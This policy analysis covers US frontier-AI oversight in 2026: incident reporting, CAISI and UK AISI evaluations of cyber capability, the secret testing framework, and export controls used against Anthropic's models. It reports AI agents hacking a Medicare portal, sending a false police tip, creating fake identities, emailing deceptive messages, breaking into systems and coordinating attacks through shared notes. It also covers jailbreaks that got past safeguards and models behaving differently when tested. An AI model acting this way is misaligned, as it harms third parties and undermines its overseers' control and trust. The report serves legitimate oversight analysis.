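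Michael's protocol could close the gap only if companies have a reason to follow it. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority, and a White House account of the October meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate delayed notification. In an interview summarised in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate. Such threats work only on companies whose incidents become known. They may also discourage reporting, since Anthropic received a public warning shortly after reporting its own incident.

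California law offers another route to enforcement. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard, even a guidance document, in place of its own if the federal reporting rules are at least about as strict as California's. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard violates California law. If the protocol met that test, and Congress did not pre-empt state law, a voluntary federal system could become binding on developers that opted in.

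There is little sign of progress since October. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article that one of its authors reposted on 3 December, still said the task force was reportedly going to make recommendations on incident reporting. This suggests that developers did not yet have a finished procedure to follow.

### The Medicare breach

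An incident in Australia shows how much difference a deadline would make. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). (Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) notes, which was still the date in the United States.)

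The other dates come from documents released to the Australian parliament and are set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The table uses 12 August as the date of discovery, although OpenAI may have noticed the breach somewhat earlier. It shows when each rule would have produced a report if it had applied.

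| Rule | Latest date for a report | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Task force's demand for immediate disclosure | 12 August | The task force made it in October |
| SB 53, 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 13 August | There was no such danger |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | The law takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | There was no known injury or catastrophic harm |
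| Quarterly report on the BIS model | October | BIS abandoned the rule, which had no specific duty to report incidents |
| Illinois audit | 2028 or later | Audits start in 2028 |
| *What OpenAI did* | *10 September* | |

OpenAI notified Australia 83 days after the breach. It apparently did not learn of the breach for the first 54 days, and then took another 29 to notify Australia. New York's deadline would have shortened the delay by 26 days and California's by 14. Neither could have shortened the first 54 days, because both periods start when the developer learns of the incident.

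The same thing happened in Philadelphia, where an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A reporting deadline should therefore come with a duty to look for incidents. If OpenAI had been required to review its agents' activity within 14 days and report anything it found within 72 hours, the report would have been due by 6 July. Reviewing billions of runs that quickly would require automated monitoring, which can miss incidents, but the federal practices already call for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, which would make these reviews easier.

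Who receives the report also matters. SB 53 would have sent it to California's emergency office, which has no duty to tell a foreign government. OpenAI eventually emailed the right agency, Services Australia, which runs Medicare, but it used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. An American protocol would need a desk staffed at all hours and an agreed way to warn victims abroad.

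### Outside assessors and whistleblowers

Outside assessors can see things that a company would not think to report, or would prefer not to. In autumn 2026 both leading developers gave some assessors unusual access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have much the same access as its employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but cannot block them. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

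Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but its arrangement is weaker. A bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see the books and stays whether or not the bank likes the results, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. A request to delay publication is also a serious limit for a monitoring office, which needs to learn of a danger before the public does. Assessors could solve this by reporting confidentially to the government, without exposing trade secrets, if their agreements allowed it.

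California's Governor Newsom recently signed one law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. These laws build a supply of assessors, but they are less useful for monitoring until developers have to give assessors access.

Employees already have access to inside information, and SB 53 protects some of them when they report dangers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting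 channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The provision's weakness is its definition of "covered" employees, which includes only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to the press, which is how the German wiki incident became public. Still, the provision gives federal officials a protected route to people inside the companies, which they otherwise lack.

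### Secrecy, burden and the danger of one large file

Developers have good reason to protect trade secrets, because a rival would pay well for their training plans. Confidential filing addresses most of this concern. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and it lets companies redact what they publish as long as they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials act on what they learn.

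Giving notice of a training run is a trivial burden for companies of this size. Investigating an incident takes substantial work, because the federal practices call for preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agent did, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting. A careful company would do most of this anyway. LawAI expects AI to make the paperwork much cheaper, but notes that companies often send inaccurate or outdated data under disclosure laws. Lower costs will not make the reports more accurate, so the money saved would be well spent on checking them.

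Legal liability may do more than cost to discourage honest reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. American aviation deals with this by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could penalise them. A similar system would suit near-misses in AI, but it would be harder to justify for a breach like the one in Australia, where the victim has a claim to know what happened.

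The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems would create a target for attackers. A list of planned training runs would be of modest use to a foreign spy, but a file describing how each company guards its weights and what flaws its agents have found in other people's software would help a spy steal the weights and attack that software. It would be safer for the central office to hold short notices and for the technical evidence to stay with the developer, where officials or assessors with a legal right of access can read it. Inspection would be slower and require more trained staff, but one successful break-in at the monitoring office would not expose every developer at once.

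## Testing models before release

An incident report contains only what a developer has noticed and decided to write down. Officials who test a model themselves can find things its developer missed. Pre-deployment evaluations happen while the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. The main civilian tester in the United States is CAISI, an office within NIST. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model.

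### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created after a 2023 executive order. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

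In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the institute published its evaluations up to September 2026 as CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include running unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology. These two duties fit together awkwardly, because the same office has to look for faults in American models and defend them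 abroad.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

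Meta was the last holdout among the major American developers. In June the administration was pressing it to submit its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Meta attended the White House meeting on testing in August and signed the White House accord, which covers model reviews, in September. These steps are not an agreement with CAISI, and neither side appears to have announced one since.

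By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, covering models already on the market and some that were still unreleased. NIST did not give a separate count of tests before release. Its announcement and its page on CAISI also omit the office's staff numbers and budget. The best indication of the office's size is Bullock's comparison with its British counterpart, which has ten times the funding. In the past year, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days before officials reportedly pushed him out, and Chris Fall replaced him.

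### How an evaluation works

An evaluation of an unreleased American model starts when the developer gives CAISI access, often to a version with reduced safeguards or none. A developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests (a model-level safeguard) and can add separate filters that screen questions and answers (system-level safeguards). Testers want both kinds off when they measure capability, because a refusal hides what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights, but they want both on when they measure what an ordinary user could obtain.

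Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The public sees little of this work. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation with Britain from the Safety Institute's time, but all the evaluations of individual models it lists since then are of Chinese models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest example of the method. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released the model's weights on 16 June, so CAISI needed no permission to test it. CAISI staff downloaded the weights, ran the model on their own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Zhipu's published results to check that they had set it up correctly.

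For the main cyber test, ExploitBench, CAISI used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached across all the flaws. Early milestones include crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker likes. A second test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

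CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
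| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answering graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

How far GLM-5.2 trails the leading American models depends heavily on the test. It is about level on science questions, where every model scores above 90 percent, and far behind at building attacks. This may be why the R Street Institute reported a gap of only one percentage point. PortBench is particularly useful because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, whereas tasks from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data and inflate the model's score. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

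To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then scales the ability scores so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance, and a model 200 points stronger has a 76 percent chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so it trailed by about four months. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight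 months behind the frontier.

A single score for ability is convenient, but it can hide differences in what models are good at. In the table, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are close on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the hacking puzzles. Officials deciding whether a model is dangerous should also look at the separate scores, since an attacker needs only the skill that suits the attack.

CAISI tested the safeguards separately, this time with the American models' filters switched on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose. These results show only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone, because anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove its refusals.

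In the biological test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models did, and in more detail. However, CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct, so the test does not establish that GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon. To find that out, researchers would have to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. NIST has published draft practices for evaluating uplift and is taking comments on them until 22 February 2027.

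Testing of an American model ends with the testers telling the developer what they found. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix. The best-known case of changes after a government review is Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The government had already restricted both models by then, so the case is weak evidence that advice alone would have been enough to prompt the changes.

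### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked faster on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and the two bodies published preliminary results a week later, before the planned release of the weights. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running any code the attacker likes, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. A CAISI report completed two weeks earlier put GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on the same benchmark. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is a reason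 not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

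One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent (95 percent confidence interval). But an attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate were 10 percent, ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They added that their test range was easier than a real network because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target built in on purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

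These two evaluations are good evidence that CAISI can produce careful, useful results quickly. But both covered models that their makers had already released, so they cannot show how much difference testing before release makes.

### Access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route for government testing when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and must consult the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI has no role of its own, although it is the office with the agreements and the experience.

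Each stage of the process in the White House order is voluntary, from the developer's inquiry about a model in development to the government's access to it for up to 30 days. This access comes before the planned release to trusted partners, organisations allowed to use the model before everyone else. It is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

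The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one, so partners could have the model to themselves for a day or for months. Some of these partners might be rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, because another section of the order directs CISA to help them get access to covered frontier models where appropriate.

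An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The order does not explain the cut, but the commercial case for it is clear. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, roughly one new version every two months. At that pace, a developer would have had its next model ready before officials finished reviewing the last one. A long voluntary review might also have attracted few developers.

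The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a new model. The clause limits only Section 3, so agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. Developers also cannot rely on the order to enforce the 30-day limit in court, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

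Congress provided no new money for any of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that some smaller companies also attended. However, a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework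 itself.

The administration said it had no plans to publish the document. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and the administration had not released it by mid-October.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible and said staff from several agencies would review them. The reviewers would hold each model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access to it. Nolan also cites a report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which seems to mean that a developer's staff could not freely use their model while the government had it. If so, the framework would partly address the danger from internal use of unreleased models, but only for the last few weeks before release.

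Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine what customers will actually get. But by then the developer has probably been using the model internally for some time, and has announced release dates, signed contracts and become reluctant to make large changes. A sensible programme would test an early version for dangerous capabilities and the final version for safeguards.

Smaller developers that publish their weights complain that they do not know whether they may submit a model for testing, or what would happen if they did. A published rulebook would let a small company find out how to qualify, but it would not remove the advantage that closed models may gain from apparent government approval.

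Critics with very different views of regulation dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would create a civilian-led federal framework, wants oversight in a civilian agency where people can question it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is particularly hard to defend when the rules are voluntary, because the public cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promises without knowing what they are.

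### What testing can miss

CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, using mostly existing tests. At that speed, a 30-day review would leave only eight days for the developer to fix whatever the testers found and for the testers to check the fixes. The week spent on Kimi K3 produced a preliminary answer about hacking but none about biology. An uplift study would probably take longer than either assessment, because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work. The 90 days in the draft order would have allowed time for such a study, so the shorter period favours a narrow cyber review.

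Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Zhipu, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also limited how much text models could read and write on each task, while a determined attacker can pay for more. Its American baselines may also be too low, because CAISI switched off the filters on those models but left their trained refusals in place. A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right approach in time.

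The testers also depend on the companies they test. CAISI can download the weights of an open model and publish what it likes, but for a closed model it needs the developer's consent. The developer also decides whether to supply a version without safeguards, which NIST says developers do "frequently". This gives CAISI a reason to avoid upsetting developers, who can stop cooperating if they dislike the results. There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders could not tell if it had, because it has not published its pre-release results on American models.

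A newer problem is that models sometimes recognise a test and mention it in their reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if a model behaves better when it suspects one, good results are poor evidence of how it will act in ordinary use.

This matters less for tests like ExploitBench, because a model that builds a working attack has shown that it can, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model might still deliberately do badly, which testers can look for by comparing its results on similar tasks. The problem is much more serious for loss of control, where the question is what a model will do when nobody is checking. Officials would learn more about that from records of real use inside the company than from tests.

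Testing can itself do harm. Nolan reports that during cyber evaluations in July, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. In a separate case, a contractor mistakenly gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's systems.

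OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face also began with an evaluation. According to OpenAI's researchers, the agents had been leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository since early May, and later used the repository to share partial attacks and assign tasks. The high-security environments in the August framework are a reasonable response to these incidents. People will need to watch the tests as they run, because reading the logs afterwards would not have stopped any of the incidents.

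### Independent assessors and trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two changes to fix the programme. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres. The candidates include Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies approve them.

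The centres' contracts restrict outside work, which protects them from pressure by AI companies. They are less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. The centres would be well placed to catch a technical error in the NSA's benchmark, but less able to object if officials treated a favoured company gently. Publishing a short summary of each assessment, with the sensitive parts removed, would help guard against such leniency.

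The federation's second proposed repair is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Such criteria might favour an organisation that runs a power grid or maintains widely used software, provided it can keep the model secure and act on what it finds. There are now no public criteria, so a hospital or software company that wants early access cannot tell whether it qualifies or why officials turned it down.

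Early access is useful to defenders. Before the order, Anthropic ran a similar scheme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Their head start was short, because within five months Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If defenders have only a few months, it matters a good deal whether officials choose them for how much software they can fix or for their connections.

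Officials have reason to keep both the test questions and the list of partners secret. The list would tell foreign spies which organisations hold an unreleased model, and some of those organisations will be easier to break into than the developer. These reasons do not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners, the stages of a review or the rules on who may apply. CAISI already publishes descriptions of its methods and the scores while keeping many of the questions private.

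## Restricting the release of a model

CAISI can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it cannot keep the model off the market. Congress has never passed a law that clearly gives any other agency that power. Officials who want to stop a release have to adapt a law written for another purpose or ask the company to wait. Within two weeks in June 2026, the Trump administration used such a law on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to wait.

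### The available powers

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline under export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require an export licence for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually imposes new controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect at once. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).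 The letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The legal weak point is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that they are still on the bureau's website. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think BIS already had that power.

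Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can distil a model by questioning it, so access gives away much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule excludes the compiled version of a program even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also reply that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that it justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters cannot block the dangerous answers. A control on the weights alone would be easier to defend legally, but it would mainly affect the developer's own foreign engineers, including some needed to fix the problem.

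Export law also does little to restrict Americans' use of a model. The June order removed the models from the American market only because Anthropic had no way to verify users' nationality. With such a check, it could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents, any of whom might misuse the model or pass its answers abroad.

The Defense Production Act, the basis for the abandoned reporting rule, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers', allocate materials and services, and collect information from industry. Congress wrote it mainly to secure production. Using it to keep a finished product off the market would do nearly the opposite, and a court would probably want clearer authority. Even the far milder reporting rule drew objections to its legal basis.

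The president has broader powers over foreign dealings under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", and a developer could argue that these include a model or its answers. The Harvard essay describes this route as less legally secure than export law.

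Agencies can also refuse to buy from a developer. In February 2026, after Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the evidence behind these measures, "The record is slim." A narrower case over a different Pentagon rule was still pending in an appeals court in Washington.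 A purchasing ban is a poor way to contain a dangerous model, because the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

Officials don't need a statute to informally ask a company to restrict a model's release, and they can tailor the request to the risk. But the company may refuse, and if it agrees, a court usually has no formal decision to review.

### From Mythos to the directive of 12 June

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and chose to give it only to the selected defenders in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then worked for weeks with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies on the approach that became Executive Order 14409.

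On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra protections, including automated filters called classifiers. Anthropic set these to refuse many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

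Amazon researchers found prompts that got around the protections. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. In the government's version of what followed, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks and summarised by Rozenshtein, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the technique gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

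Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before making Mythos or Fable available to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

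Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using it to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreigner. Commerce had also never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (A rule on exporting weights, which the administration withdrew in 2025, would not have covered access either.)

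The letter contained no facts about the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that recalling models for such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

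Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable was unusually dangerous. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

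The government has explained its decision in less detail. At a House hearing in July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", then said that such assessments were done elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, the government's own testers did not think the safeguards were weak. Officials may have had other evidence, but outsiders who haven't seen it have little reason to think that Fable was more dangerous than models the government did not restrict.

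### The end of the restrictions and the release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

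Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It had also made four commitments:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks
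- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common industry standard

Lutnick said only that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for almost two years, so it might have offered much of this anyway. But with its two best models offline, it was in a weak position to refuse, and nobody outside the talks can tell which promises the government required before lifting the controls.

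Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users who needed them.

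There was some reason for caution. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete an attack by itself.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Chief executive Sam Altman later said the company had made many changes during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview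 began.

### Licensing without a statute

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article on the subject, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. In his view, the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public may have it, all without authorisation from Congress. His argument depends on the government's requests carrying a threat. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch it did not want just after Anthropic had lost its two best models, so OpenAI's agreement is poor evidence that it felt free to refuse. Conner also worries about favouritism, since officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

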